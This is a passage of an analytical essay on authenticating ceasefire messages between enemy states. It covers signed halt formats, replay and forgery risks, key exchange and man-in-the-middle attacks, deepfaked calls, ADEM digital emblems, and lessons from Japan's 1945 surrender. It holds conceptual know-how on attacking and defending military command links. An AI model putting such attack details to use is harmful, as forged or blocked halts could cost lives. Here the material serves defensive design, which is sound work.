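| Signature | 64 bytes | Forgery, or a change to any other field |

With agreed codes, everything except the signature fits into 23 bytes. An elliptic-curve signature brings the total to 87 bytes, which takes just over nine seconds to send at 75 bits a second. Even the smallest ML-DSA signature would take so long to send that the start time would pass before the last byte arrived. A would have to set a later start time, and B would have to accept older messages.

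On the slow link, B's gateway would work through these steps:

1. At 14:05:09 the last byte arrives. B checks the length, sender and recipient first, because these checks cost almost nothing and get rid of most junk.
2. B looks up key A-17, confirms that it still accepts that key, and checks the signature, all within a few milliseconds. Until the signature passes, B must not update its counter. Otherwise a forger could send a halt with the highest possible sequence number, and B would reject every genuine halt after it.
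3. B confirms that 118 is higher than 117, the last number it accepted. It saves 118 in permanent memory before doing anything else, so that a power cut cannot make it accept the same message twice.
4. B compares the time of issue with its own clock. The message is nine seconds old, within the 20-second limit. B would also reject a message dated more than two seconds in the future.
5. B checks that the start comes before the expiry, that the halt is no longer than the two states allow for key A-17, and that it recognizes the codes for area and weapons. If it does not recognize a code, it rejects the whole message instead of guessing.
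6. If B wants a challenge, it sends 16 random bytes, which takes 1.7 seconds, and A returns a signature in 6.8 seconds. It is now about 14:05:18, or somewhat later if the radios are slow to switch between sending and receiving.
7. B orders its guns in sector 4 to stop at 14:05:30 and sends A an acknowledgement. The order has about 12 seconds to reach them.

A can send several copies of the halt in case some get lost. B recognizes the copies by their message number and repeats its acknowledgement without starting a new halt. On a fast link, the exchange could take less than a second.

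B should sign its acknowledgement and include the number and hash of A's halt. Otherwise, an attacker could pass off an old acknowledgement as a new one. In an example from Preuß Mattsson and colleagues, the owner of a lock sends "lock", but the attacker blocks the command and delivers the acknowledgement of an earlier "unlock". The owner takes this as confirmation and leaves the door unlocked. In the same way, A might mistake yesterday's acknowledgement for today's and stop firing while B continues.

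The acknowledgement should also state exactly what B has done. B's gateway may receive a halt that B's commander then refuses, or B may order a stop that has not reached every gun. If no acknowledgement arrives, A can't tell whether B refused, the halt got lost, or somebody blocked the reply.

### Ending a halt

The two sides also need a rule for resuming fire. A false message that ends a halt is as dangerous as a false halt message. If B believes it, B will fire at A's forces while they are still holding their fire, and A will see a violation.

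Under automatic expiry, the halt ends at the time in the message unless both sides extend it. Neither side has to send a message to end it, so a jammer cannot keep B's guns silent beyond 14:25:30. But both sides know exactly when firing may resume, so each has a reason to shoot first. Clock errors can make this worse. If A's clock is three seconds fast, A will open fire while B still expects quiet. The two sides can allow for this by stopping a few seconds early and resuming a few seconds late.

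Alternatively, the halt could last until A sends a signed resume message. It would then continue by default, which gives negotiators more time. But an attacker who blocks the resume message could leave B holding fire after A has started firing again. A would also decide when B may fire, which few governments would accept.

A sensible compromise is for the halt to last until its expiry time unless either side ends it earlier with a signed message. The rule could require two minutes' notice, so that A could not end the halt and fire in the same second. A's message would release B from its promise, but only B's own commanders could order B's weapons to fire.

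Confusion about expiry can arise even between generals who talk by telephone. According to Daily Excelsior's *No expiry date in Indo-Pak understanding*, India and Pakistan first agreed to stop firing for two days in May 2025, then decided on 12 May to continue the halt. Pakistan's foreign minister later told its Senate that the ceasefire ran until 18 May. Media reports that it was about to lapse spread until officials on both sides said it had no expiry date, as Dawn reported. An automated battery that had recorded 18 May as the expiry might have resumed fire that day.

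An extension should be a new halt with its own number and expiry, and A should send it several minutes before the old one ends. If B does not acknowledge the extension, A should assume that B will resume firing when the old halt expires.

### What silence should mean

Authentication does not ensure that a message arrives. If jamming blocks the signal, B never receives A's signed message. A can repeat the message, change frequency or use several routes, but it cannot guarantee that a copy will get through.

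With a stop order, B's weapons keep firing until they receive a halt, so jamming causes missed halts. B could instead have its own command send every weapon short-lived signed permissions to fire. To obey A's halt, B's gateway would stop renewing the permissions. A weapon that received no renewal would also stop, so jamming would cause false halts even if nobody forged a message.

The case for continuing to fight when messages stop arriving is that war destroys communications, often just before an attack. If B's air defence stopped firing whenever it lost contact, A could jam it and send in bombers. A jammer is much cheaper than the weapons it would disable. The objection is that a halt may be needed most when the fighting has cut the links, and that a third state could keep the war going by jamming both capitals' communications.

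The argument for stopping is that B's weapons should not keep firing once B can no longer call them off. A drone that has lost contact cannot learn about a ceasefire or about civilians who have entered the area. The objection is that B's enemy will exploit the rule by jamming B's communications to stop its weapons. After losing the use of guns this way, B's officers may also make firing permissions last so long that their expiry hardly matters.

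Even ordinary radio faults create a trade-off between avoiding needless stops and halting quickly. Suppose B renews permissions every 20 seconds, one renewal in ten is lost, and a drone stops after missing three in a row. If the losses are independent, each drone will stop needlessly about four times a day. Requiring six misses would reduce that to about once every eight months, but a drone could then keep firing for two minutes after B's commanders wanted it to stop. Jamming worsens the trade-off because it blocks many renewals in a row.

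B can set different defaults for different weapons. It could let air-defence guns over its own cities keep operating when no messages arrive, and require permissions for attack drones over A's territory, where an unwanted shot is more likely to widen the war. Losing contact during a halt should not end it early, because the weapons already have the expiry time and can wait until then.

### Agreeing to stop together

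So far, A has asked B to halt and B has decided whether to do so. If each side will stop only when it is sure that the other will stop too, cryptography cannot give them that certainty, even if both are honest.

In what computer scientists call the coordinated attack problem, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but whichever attacks alone will lose. Their only link is a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends an acknowledgement, but does not know whether A received it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but would not know whether that message arrived either, so the exchange would never end.

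Halpern and Moses set out the proof that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee joint action when messages may be lost in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). The proof also applies to a mutual halt. Assume that neither side stops if no messages get through, and that ten is the fewest deliveries after which any plan can guarantee a joint stop. Whoever sends the tenth message stops without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that nobody stops alone, the receiver must stop even if the tenth message is lost. Nine deliveries are therefore enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every other number.

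The generals lack common knowledge. Each must know the plan, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level. Halpern and Moses also proved that over such a link, no plan can guarantee even that one side will eventually act if the other does.

Real armies can accept less than a guarantee. If A sends ten copies of its last message and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But that assumes the losses are independent, and a jammer may block all ten. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that in the situations this problem represents, the chance of delivery is often hard to estimate.

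If delivery is reliable, giving a halt a start time in the near future lets both sides stop almost together without any acknowledgement. Suppose both sides are certain that every message arrives within 20 seconds and that their clocks agree to within one second. A halt set to start 30 seconds after A sends it will then stop both sides within a second of each other. A jammer removes the certainty about delivery, so A again cannot be sure that B will stop.

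The proof assumes that silence means carry on, and the result changes if silence means stop. Halpern and Moses describe an exchange, meant as a logical example, that two enemies could adapt. Each side sends the other a signed "continue" every minute, but only if it has received all the earlier ones. If A's message of 14:03 is lost, B stops at 14:04 and sends nothing. A notices the gap and stops at 14:05. If their clocks agree, the two sides always stop within a minute of each other, whichever messages a jammer blocks. Either side can call a halt by falling silent, but a jammer can also cause one, so states would probably accept this scheme only where both would rather risk an unwanted pause than an unwanted battle.

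### Why neither side wants to stop first

Even over a perfect link, whoever stops first is exposed until the other follows. If B stops first and A has 100 automated guns in range, each firing six rounds a minute, A can fire up to 100 rounds in a ten-second gap while B cannot fire back. In a twelve-hour gap, B could lose the war. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a similar problem on a much longer timescale. In its model of two countries racing to develop AI, the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months before its rival overtakes it, while a mutual pause can last longer.

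A side may also lose from a halt that both sides observe. After a truce around the Russian-occupied Ukrainian city of Oleshky in autumn 2026, Ukraine's military accused Russia of using the truce to rotate troops, strengthen positions and bring in ammunition, according to The Yeshiva World's *TRUCE ENDS* (2026).

In a time-triggered halt, both sides stop at the same moment by their own clocks, so neither has to go first. India and Pakistan did this in their May 2025 ceasefire. But advance notice gives each side time for a last round of attacks, and if the notice is too short, the order may not reach every unit.

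In a staged halt, one side must stop first. Under the plan President Trump announced for Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran was to stop first and Israel 12 hours later (Fortune, 2025). Trump said the halt would start "approximately 6 hours from now" (quoted in Full Fact, *What do we know about the Israel-Iran ceasefire timeline*, 2025). The next day he complained that Israel had dropped a huge load of bombs in the first of its 12 hours (Fox News, 2025). Israel said Iran had fired two missiles after the truce began, which Iran denied. The ceasefire still appeared to be holding by 25 June. An exact start time would have removed some of the confusion, but Israel would still have had 12 hours to strike.

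A and B can reduce their risk by halting in stages. They could begin with two minutes in sector 4, use radar to check that the guns have stopped, and then agree on 20 minutes or add another sector. Each side then has some evidence of the other's conduct before it risks more. Short halts also limit what a forger can gain.

Recent ceasefires give this approach some support. The Oleshky truce covered one small area for six days, and neither side reported violations. It ended on schedule on 1 November after Russia refused an extension, according to *Longest truce of Ukraine war ends in Kherson* (The Straits Times, 2026). By contrast, fighting continued along the front during a wider three-day ceasefire in May, according to *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026). *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (Al Bawaba, 2026) reported that a 60-day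 ceasefire the United States and Iran signed on 17 June 2026 lasted little more than a week in practice.

These are only a few cases, and Oleshky had the added advantages of a humanitarian purpose and the US first lady as broker. Arhirova (2026), in *A ceasefire in a devastated Ukrainian city holds*, points out that both governments wanted President Trump's approval, which gave each a reason to hold its fire whether or not it trusted the other's promises.

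## Exchanging keys before a crisis

A tag or signature protects B only if B already holds the right key. A key that B receives over a network that an enemy controls may be an impostor's instead of A's. If so, every later check will accept the impostor's messages and reject A's.

### How an intermediary takes over an exchange

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two parties to agree on a secret key while others listen. A and B openly choose a prime, such as 101, and a starting number, such as 2. A picks the secret number 7, divides 2⁷ by 101 and sends B the remainder, 27. B picks 11, does the same with 2¹¹ and sends 28. A then computes 28⁷ mod 101 and B computes 27¹¹ mod 101. Both get 61, because each has in effect computed 2⁷⁷ mod 101.

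An eavesdropper sees 27 and 28, but needs to know which power of 2 produced one of them. With the prime 101, finding that power takes at most 100 tries. With a 617-digit prime, nobody knows a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer.

An attacker who can replace messages does not have to solve that problem. Suppose an intermediary on the line picks the secret number 5, computes 2⁵ = 32, and sends 32 to both sides in place of the real numbers:

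| | State A | Intermediary | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Sends | 27 | 32 to each side | 28 |
| Receives | 32 | 27 from A, 28 from B | 32 |
| Resulting key | 39 | 39 with A, 69 with B | 69 |

A shares key 39 with the intermediary and B shares key 69 with it, but A and B share no key with each other. When A sends a halt for sector 4 with a tag made from key 39, the intermediary can change it to sector 1, make a new tag with key 69 and pass it on. B's equipment will accept the tag. Newer key exchanges that resist quantum computers have the same weakness, because nothing in the arithmetic connects the number 32 with a particular government.

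The intermediary has to keep intercepting all messages between A and B indefinitely. If one of A's messages reaches B by another route, its tag will be wrong, and B may become suspicious.

A could sign its half of the exchange, but B would need A's verifying key to check the signature, and the intermediary could replace that key too. A certificate, which is a signed statement of who owns a key, helps only if B can trust the key that signed it. The chain has to begin with a trust anchor, a key that B accepts because of how it arrived, so at least one step must happen outside the network that the attacker controls. Once each side has the other's verifying key, they can sign their halves of a Diffie-Hellman exchange and make new shared keys over any line.

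### Delivering the first key

A verifying key is easier to deliver than a shared secret key. A courier has to keep a shared key both unaltered and unseen, but a verifying key only has to arrive unaltered, because a spy who photographs it gains almost nothing. B can also check a verifying key against its fingerprint, a 64-character hash of the key.

Enemies have several ways to take this first step:

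| First step | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in person | High: two delegations and a place both accept | Days to months | A disloyal delegate can swap the key |
| Diplomatic courier | Moderate, if the embassies are open | One to several days | Somebody may open the pouch |
| Neutral state | Moderate, plus a political debt | Hours to days | The neutral can become the intermediary |
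| Reading the fingerprint aloud | Almost nothing | About a minute | Somebody may imitate or alter the voice |
| Public announcement | Low | Minutes online, a day in print | An attacker may change the copy that B reads |

Meeting in person gives B the best evidence that a key is A's, especially if B already knows A's representative. CATALINK's shared keys would also require a meeting. The equipment can be simple. SATW's *Digital trust* describes work at ETH Zurich on letting two people who meet for the first time exchange keys by shaking their phones. Officials from enemy states would probably prefer a printed card, which cannot carry malicious software.

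Couriers carried the hotline's key tapes via the embassies. The 1961 Vienna Convention forbids a host state from stopping or inspecting a diplomatic pouch, but Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, point out that officials have to check a courier's credentials, and that these checks have often breached the protection. They suggest a digital marking that customs officers could check from a distance. A signed record of that check would not prove that nobody had opened the pouch, so A would still need tamper-evident seals.

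A neutral state that relays both keys could tamper with them just as the intermediary could. A spy in its foreign ministry could replace both keys with their own and forge halt messages in either direction. A and B can reduce this risk by each sending copies of their key through two neutral states that are unlikely to conspire, then comparing the copies they receive.

If A prints its fingerprint in newspapers and circulates it at the United Nations, an attacker may be able to alter a web page on its way to B but would struggle to alter every printed copy. A can also read the papers and protest if the fingerprint is wrong.

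Combining routes helps most. If a courier delivers the key and A's general later reads its fingerprint over the telephone, an attacker has to compromise both routes. B should insist on hearing the full fingerprint. If the general read only the first eight characters, an attacker could generate keys until one had a fingerprint starting with the same eight, which would take about four billion tries.

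### After the embassies close

When two states break off relations, each can ask a neutral state, called a protecting power, to look after its interests in the other's capital. Switzerland became the protecting power for the United States in Iran in 1980, and in January 2020 Washington used the Swiss embassy to pass a message to Tehran after killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. But a protecting power may have to leave too. Switzerland temporarily closed its Tehran embassy in June 2025 because of the fighting.

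Enemies can still exchange keys through some contacts that continue after their embassies close. Ukraine broke off relations with Russia in February 2022, but the two countries have since exchanged prisoners many times, and their delegations met in Istanbul in 2025. An officer at such a meeting could hand over a card printed with a key's fingerprint. Most enemies also keep missions at the United Nations in New York. These routes take days, so they suit a long war better than a crisis that has just begun. Keys exchanged earlier still work after the embassies close.

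AI has weakened the quickest way to verify a key, which is to read its fingerprint aloud on a call. In September 2024, US Senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with somebody who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious only because the caller asked strange questions. Recognizing a face or voice on a call is therefore poor evidence that a key is genuine.

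Questions about shared memories can expose an impostor, but not an intermediary who lets the real general talk and changes only the fingerprint. IBM researchers demonstrated this kind of attack in 2024 with software that replaced a spoken bank account number during a live conversation. B would hear the general's real voice and memories, but a false 64-character fingerprint. Meeting in person avoids the problem, as does checking the fingerprint against copies that A has already published in several places.

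### A key server run by rival militaries

Eric Grosse proposed a more permanent arrangement before work on CATALINK began. In *Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019), he suggested that competing militaries jointly build and run a server for public keys as a confidence-building measure. Everything on it would be open and easy to verify and back up, but a failure would matter enough "to focus the mind". The militaries could then build hotlines together from open-source code.

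Grosse argues that each nuclear power benefits if its rivals also have secure communications. A leader who fears losing contact with their forces has a reason to let lower commanders decide on their own, which makes an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. Under the proposal, each side would have to thoroughly review and then run code written by its enemies.

An insider at a key server could give B a false key for A, which would let an intermediary impersonate A. A public log can expose this if its operators may add entries but never change or remove them. The operators combine the entries in a Merkle tree and publish the new root every day. Twenty hashes are enough to show that a particular key is among a million entries.

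Suppose an insider tries to plant a false key for A:

- If the insider adds the key openly, A's staff will see an entry under A's name that they did not make.
- If the insider shows the key only to B, B's copy of the log will have a different root from A's. The two sides can discover this by comparing 64 characters over the telephone or through a neutral.
- If the insider deletes the key afterwards, the server can no longer produce the hashes that connect the old root to the new one.

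Websites already use logs of this kind, partly because of an intermediary attack in 2011. Intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites' keys, and issued a false certificate for Google. Investigators found that computers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had relied on it.

A log exposes a false key only after somebody has entered it, so B could still act on the key before A noticed. B could wait three days before trusting any new entry, which is reasonable in peacetime but not during a battle. The log also needs its own trust anchors. Each military has to deliver a first key by some other route so the server can verify who is entitled to add entries under that military's name.

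### A sign that enemies can check

The most developed system for letting combatants check signatures across a front line is the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM. It marks the computers of hospitals and relief organizations as protected under the laws of war, like a red cross on a roof. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) invited two research groups to design such an emblem in 2020. The ICRC chose ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Felix Linker, ADEM's lead designer, notes that, unlike most security systems, it serves the people a defender wants to keep out (Linker (2026), in *The Digital Emblem*).

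ADEM has three roles. An issuer, such as a hospital, signs emblems for its own computers. An authority, usually a state, confirms that the issuer is entitled to protection. A validator, typically a military unit or its attack software, checks the emblem before doing damage.

Anyone can create a key and sign an emblem, so authorities sign endorsements stating that a key belongs to a particular organization and that the organization may issue emblems. Linker and Basin give the example of the Free Doctors, a charity working in a war between two countries. The charity asks each country for an endorsement and sends both with every emblem. Each country checks only its own endorsement, so neither has to trust the other.

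Suppose State B's attack software reaches a server in State A that carries the Free Doctors' emblem. Under Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, the check runs roughly as follows:

1. The software reads which network addresses the emblem covers and when it expires.
2. It checks the emblem's signature and follows the charity's internal endorsements up to its root key, the key that outsiders endorse.
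3. It looks for an endorsement of that root key by B's own government, whose verifying key B's army loaded beforehand.
4. It confirms that nothing has expired and that the emblem stays within the endorsement's limits. B may, for example, have endorsed only certain addresses or set a maximum lifetime.

If B's government has not endorsed the charity, the software may accept an endorsement from an ally or from an organization B trusts. If the software finds only an unknown key, Linker advises checking the key through another channel.

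No central authority decides which organizations qualify. A web browser, by contrast, comes with a list of companies, any of which can vouch for any website. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, explain that no international body controls the use of the physical emblems either. Misuse is easier without a central authority, so ADEM tries to make it traceable. Each organization has to put a hash of its root key into a web certificate, which goes into public logs. The organization then cannot show different keys to different states, or later deny that a key was its own.

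A validator must also be able to check an emblem without revealing its interest. If A could detect B's checks, it could put emblems on ordinary military computers to learn when B was trying to break in. In *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker 2024), protected computers therefore send their emblems to everyone who connects, without being asked, so B's connection looks like any other.

According to Linker, the designers have formally proved ADEM's security properties. The proofs consider an attacker who controls the network, but a dishonest government can do more than that. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025), co-written by ADEM's co-designer David Basin, shows that A could give a military computer the network address of a protected one, or route its traffic through a hospital. The emblem would still be valid, but B would be looking at the wrong machine.

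The proposed alternative puts a secure hardware module in each protected device. The module adds a proof to every encrypted connection the device starts, which takes about 144 milliseconds. B can confirm that the proof comes from the device running B's spy program, without A or the module detecting the check. But B has to break into the device first, and the method fails if A extracts the module's secret key, as researchers have done with similar hardware.

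### The emblem's progress in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. The charter the IETF announced calls for three documents in strict order: requirements, an architecture and a protocol. The group planned a final review of the requirements for November 2025. In July 2026, the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* still listed the requirements as a draft, and as the only document the group had adopted. It listed ADEM's specifications only as individual proposals, which were due to expire that month.

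The charter also limits the first protocol to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Linker has drafted a way to publish emblems there, but B has to look them up, which may leave a trace. The group's draft allows some risk of detection if B can hide among enough other users. *DIEM Architecture Example* (Jensen, 2026), an architecture sketch, leaves who the authorities are and why a validator should trust them to be defined for each type of emblem.

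The ICRC presented a prototype of a digital humanitarian emblem in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Testing and refining it will take several years, and states will have to amend the Geneva Conventions' protocols or negotiate a new one, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) lists who may certify a humanitarian organization among the open questions.

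Rival powers have shown some interest. The designers first tested the prototype with NATO in a 2025 exercise. In November 2026, a Chinese internet conference in Wuzhen selected the project as an outstanding case, as the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports. Neither the test nor the selection commits a government to respecting the emblem.

### Where a halt differs from an emblem

A and B could borrow much of ADEM's format, but a halt message does a different job:

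| | Emblem | Halt message |
|---|---|---|
| What it states | A lasting legal status | A decision to stop for a short time |
| Whose word B needs | Its own government's or an ally's | State A's |
| Intended reader | Anybody who might attack | State B |
| Lifetime | 31 days in the specification's example | 20 minutes |
| If somebody sends a copy | Harmless while the status lasts | A replay attack |
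| Response | None, so that the check stays hidden | A signed acknowledgement |
| Cost of believing a false one | B spares a military target | B may lose a sector |

The decisive difference is that B needs A's word for a halt. B's government can judge for itself whether the Free Doctors run hospitals, but only A can decide that A's guns will stop firing, so B cannot replace A's signature with its own.

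B can, however, endorse A's key. Its government could sign a statement that key A-17 belongs to A's command in the sector, and that B's forces may accept halts of up to 20 minutes from it until the end of May. B's equipment would then need only B's government key as its trust anchor. It would check B's endorsement and then A's signature. B's government would still have to get A's key by one of the routes above.

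Emblems and halts also differ in law. B already has a duty to spare a hospital, and the emblem only shows where the hospital is. Obeying a halt means giving up attacks that may be lawful, so B can reasonably demand stronger proof. An unsigned halt should have no effect, even though an unsigned emblem still marks a computer as protected under ADEM's draft.

An emblem may also lead a drone to spare a target without its operators ever finding out, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out in considering emblems for medical units facing autonomous weapons. The operators then cannot investigate whether the emblem was justified. B's gateway should therefore record every halt it accepts and report it to a commander.

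### Whose keys to exchange

The two states also have to decide who may hold a key for halts. Suppose each has one leader, six theatre commands (headquarters that each run the war in one region) and 400 combat units:

| Who holds keys | Verifying keys to exchange | Shared keys, if every holder can write to every enemy holder |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders only | 2 | 2 |
| Theatre commands | 12 | 72 |
| Units | 800 | 320,000 |

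The shared-key figures count a separate key for each direction. Public-key cryptography requires far fewer keys, but someone still has to confirm that each of the 800 public keys belongs to the right unit.

Giving keys only to national leaders makes it clearest who has authority, which is why CATALINK's developers insist on it. With only two keys, two trusted envoys can complete the exchange in an afternoon. But a president may be out of reach when fighting starts, and is unlikely to know local military boundaries, such as where sector 4 ends.

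A theatre commander knows the sector and can order its guns to stop, so keys at this level would suit short halts within one region. The political objection is that a commander might use the key to save troops from an attack that the government wants to continue, and B could not tell from the signature whether the government had approved the halt.

Giving keys to units is fastest and would still work if both headquarters lost contact with the front. Two battalions that started fighting by accident could stop by themselves. However, units lose equipment, move and merge, so the list of keys would soon be out of date. A list of 400 units would also reveal much to the enemy about how the army is organized. Governments have also long disliked truces that soldiers arrange among themselves. After British and German troops stopped fighting along parts of the front at Christmas 1914, senior commanders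 forbade further truces.

The two states' envoys could exchange one root key each, so that the states do not have to deliver every key by hand. A could then use its root key to endorse the keys of its six theatre commands, with each endorsement specifying the region, the longest permitted halt and an expiry date. ADEM's endorsements also specify whether a key may endorse others, and A could use the same restriction to stop a theatre command from creating keys for its units without permission.

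An endorsement with an elliptic-curve key and signature is about 116 bytes long and takes a little over 12 seconds to send at 75 bits a second. A should therefore send all six in peacetime, so that B can check and store them before a crisis. A thief with the root key could endorse any number of false commands, but A needs that key only a few times a year and can keep it offline in a safe.

This arrangement seems the best fit for sector 4. The theatre command can request a 20-minute halt without involving the president, but a halt along the whole front would still need a key that only the leadership controls.

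## Where the check is made and who built the equipment

Once State B has State A's verifying key, it has to decide which of its machines will use the key. B can keep the key on a few computers at its command posts or load it into every gun and drone. B also has to decide whose equipment to trust, because a rigged device can accept a forged halt message even if the cryptography is sound.

### Gateway, direct recognition and joint signature

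With a gateway, B's command checks A's message on behalf of all B's forces:

1. A sends its signed halt to the gateway, which checks it with A's verifying key.
2. A duty officer accepts or refuses the halt, or the gateway applies a rule that B's commanders approved earlier.
3. The gateway writes a new stop order and signs it with B's own key.
4. Each weapon checks B's signature and stops. It holds no key of A's, so A's original message has no effect on it.

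With direct recognition, A broadcasts the halt. Each of B's weapons checks it with A's verifying key and stops without a new order from B.

A joint signature is an intermediate option. The weapons hold both states' verifying keys and stop only when they receive a halt message signed by both A and B. B's gateway checks A's message as before, but adds B's signature to A's instead of replacing it. Simmons's chained channels similarly required signatures from both host and monitor.

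| | Gateway | Direct recognition | Joint signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending time at 75 bits a second | 19 seconds | 9 seconds | 16 to 25 seconds |
| Devices that read A's messages | A few | Every weapon | Every weapon |
| What a thief with A's signing key still needs | The gateway's approval | Nothing | B's signature |
| A weapon out of contact with B's command | Misses the halt | Stops if it hears A | Misses the halt, unless B's signature arrives another way |
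| Who answers for the stop in B | Whoever approved it | Whoever loaded A's key and set its limits | Whoever signed for B |

The sending times are for the 87-byte halt with an elliptic-curve signature. The joint signature takes 16 seconds if the weapons have already recorded A's broadcast, because B then only has to send its own signature. B's internal network will often be much faster than 75 bits a second, and then most of the delay comes from the officer who has to decide. The weapons' age limit has to allow for these delays. With a limit of 20 seconds, they would reject a halt that took 25 seconds to reach them with both signatures.

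Direct recognition is the fastest design, but it lets an enemy send data straight to the software in B's weapons, and all drones of the same model share the same software flaws. A gateway exposes only a few computers, which B can guard and repair, but those computers become targets, and no halt gets through if somebody destroys them all.

Someone who steals A's signing key can stop every weapon that accepts the key, up to the limits B has set for it, before anyone in B can object. If halts go through a gateway, an officer there can look at the radar or telephone A before passing them on. But if B lets the gateway accept halts automatically, it will pass on the thief's halts too. The gateway's only remaining advantage is that B can apply further limits in one place, such as one halt per sector per day.

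A joint signature also prevents a disloyal gateway operator among B's own staff from forging a halt from A, because the weapons check for A's signature. This helps only if the operator can't send the weapons an ordinary stop order instead. The operator can still block a genuine halt by refusing to sign it.

Forden (2020), in *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control*, makes a similar case for moving the check into the weapon, but for orders from a state's own command. Each American nuclear weapon would verify the command authority's signature, so that an intruder in the network between them could not forge a launch order. That removes intermediaries between a weapon and its owner, whereas if B's weapons recognized A's halts directly, B's command would have no part in a decision it may want to make itself.

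If a weapon has lost contact with B's command, only direct recognition lets it obey a new halt. B could get part of this benefit by signing a statement each morning, which might say that its weapons may accept one halt of up to 20 minutes in sector 4 from key A-17 that day. A drone that lost contact at noon could then obey a halt signed by A, because it would already hold B's signed permission. But, as with direct recognition, someone who stole A's key would face no second check that day.

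Who is responsible if A's bombers cross sector 4 during the pause also depends on the design. With a gateway or a live joint signature, B has a record of which officer approved the halt. With direct recognition, no one in B approves the halt at the time, so responsibility falls on the people who loaded the key and set its limits, perhaps months earlier.

### How Japan's forces stopped in 1945

Japan's surrender worked like a gateway on a very large scale. In its note of 14 August 1945 ("The World and Japan" Database, 1945), Japan told the Allies that the emperor was prepared to order all Japanese forces, wherever they were, to cease operations. The next day General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander, addressed his instructions to the emperor, the government and Imperial General Headquarters, not to Japanese units. According to *Surrender on the Air*, the Americans also sent one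 message on a weather frequency that the Japanese were known to monitor, and were still waiting for an acknowledgement at 16:00.

The Allies wrote the stop order in Japan's name. *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* gave MacArthur the text of General Order No. 1, in which Imperial General Headquarters, "by direction of the Emperor", orders its commanders to cease hostilities.

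Both governments doubted that an order would be enough. The Truman Library Institute's *WWII 80* (2025) reports that officials on both sides knew Japanese commanders would find surrender hard to accept. The commanders had not always followed the emperor's wishes. Earlier that year the military had rejected his call for a new offensive in China, according to the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*. In August the commander in China, General Okamura Yasuji, cabled Tokyo to oppose surrender.

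Tokyo therefore sent members of the imperial family to the fronts to ensure obedience. Prince Asaka went to China, Prince Takeda to Manchuria and Prince Kan'in to South-East Asia. The Evening Star's *Emperor Ensures Obedience* (1945) reports Japan's estimate that the ceasefire would take six days to take effect in China, eight in Bougainville and 12 in New Guinea. MacArthur promised the princes safe conduct. A gateway depends on this kind of help from the enemy, because B's command cannot pass on a halt if A keeps attacking its communications.

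The princes' main job was to persuade senior commanders to obey the surrender order. Most of the commanders already knew about the surrender from official messages and the emperor's broadcast of 15 August. A general who met a prince could also be sure that the order came from the palace, and could ask whether the emperor really meant it. But the episode is better evidence that forces want to hear such an order from their own side than that they doubted who had sent it.

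Even an order from one's own side can be false. On the night before the broadcast, officers who wanted to continue the war killed General Mori Takeshi, commander of the Imperial Guards. According to Time, they forged an order in Mori's name and sealed it with his official stamp. The order was for the guards to occupy the palace and cut its communications. Troops obeyed for several hours, until the regional army command told them it was forged. The historian Richard Frank thinks the plot had little chance of success, but the stamp served as a signing key and worked as well for Mori's killers as it had for him. If B's weapons accept orders only from B's gateway, B has to guard the gateway's key at least as carefully as it checks A's messages.

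A stop order from one's own command does not show that the enemy has stopped. On 17 August the Japanese Government (1945) telegraphed MacArthur's headquarters to ask for a halt to the Soviet offensive, which was still under way.

### Hiroo Onoda's missed halt

Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda was cut off from his command on the Philippine island of Lubang, with orders never to surrender. In October 1945 he saw a leaflet saying the war was over and took it for Allied propaganda. Around the end of the year, aircraft dropped a surrender order from General Yamashita Tomoyuki, the commander of Onoda's army. Onoda and his three companions studied it and decided it was fake. In 1952 they also dismissed letters and photographs from their families.

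Onoda later said the leaflets were full of mistakes, which made him suspect an American plot, according to the BBC's *Japan WW2 soldier who refused to surrender Hiroo Onoda dies*. In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Suzuki Norio, found him on Lubang. Onoda told Suzuki he would stop fighting only on orders from a superior. The Japanese government traced Major Taniguchi Yoshimi, who had given Onoda his last instructions and had since become a bookseller. Taniguchi flew to the island and read out the order on 9 March, and Onoda surrendered the next day. By then he had killed as many as 30 people there.

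Yamashita's order came from Onoda's own chain of command, but the enemy delivered it, and Onoda had no way to authenticate it independently of the messenger. A digital signature allows this, because if B's drone can check B's signature, it can authenticate the message no matter whose transmitter sent it. Under the joint-signature design, B could therefore sign a halt and let A broadcast it with both signatures, reaching drones that B's own radios could not.

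The case also shows the danger of relying on a single source of orders. If Taniguchi had died, perhaps nobody could have given Onoda an order he would accept. Similarly, if a weapon accepts orders from only one command post and a missile destroys that post, there could be no one left who can give it a valid order.

It is unclear how much Onoda misjudged. He had a transistor radio and access to newspapers, and the ghostwriter of his autobiography later said that Onoda knew the war had ended. If so, he had enough proof that he should stop but was unwilling to. An enemy could use the same excuse by ignoring a valid halt message and claiming that it had failed a check.

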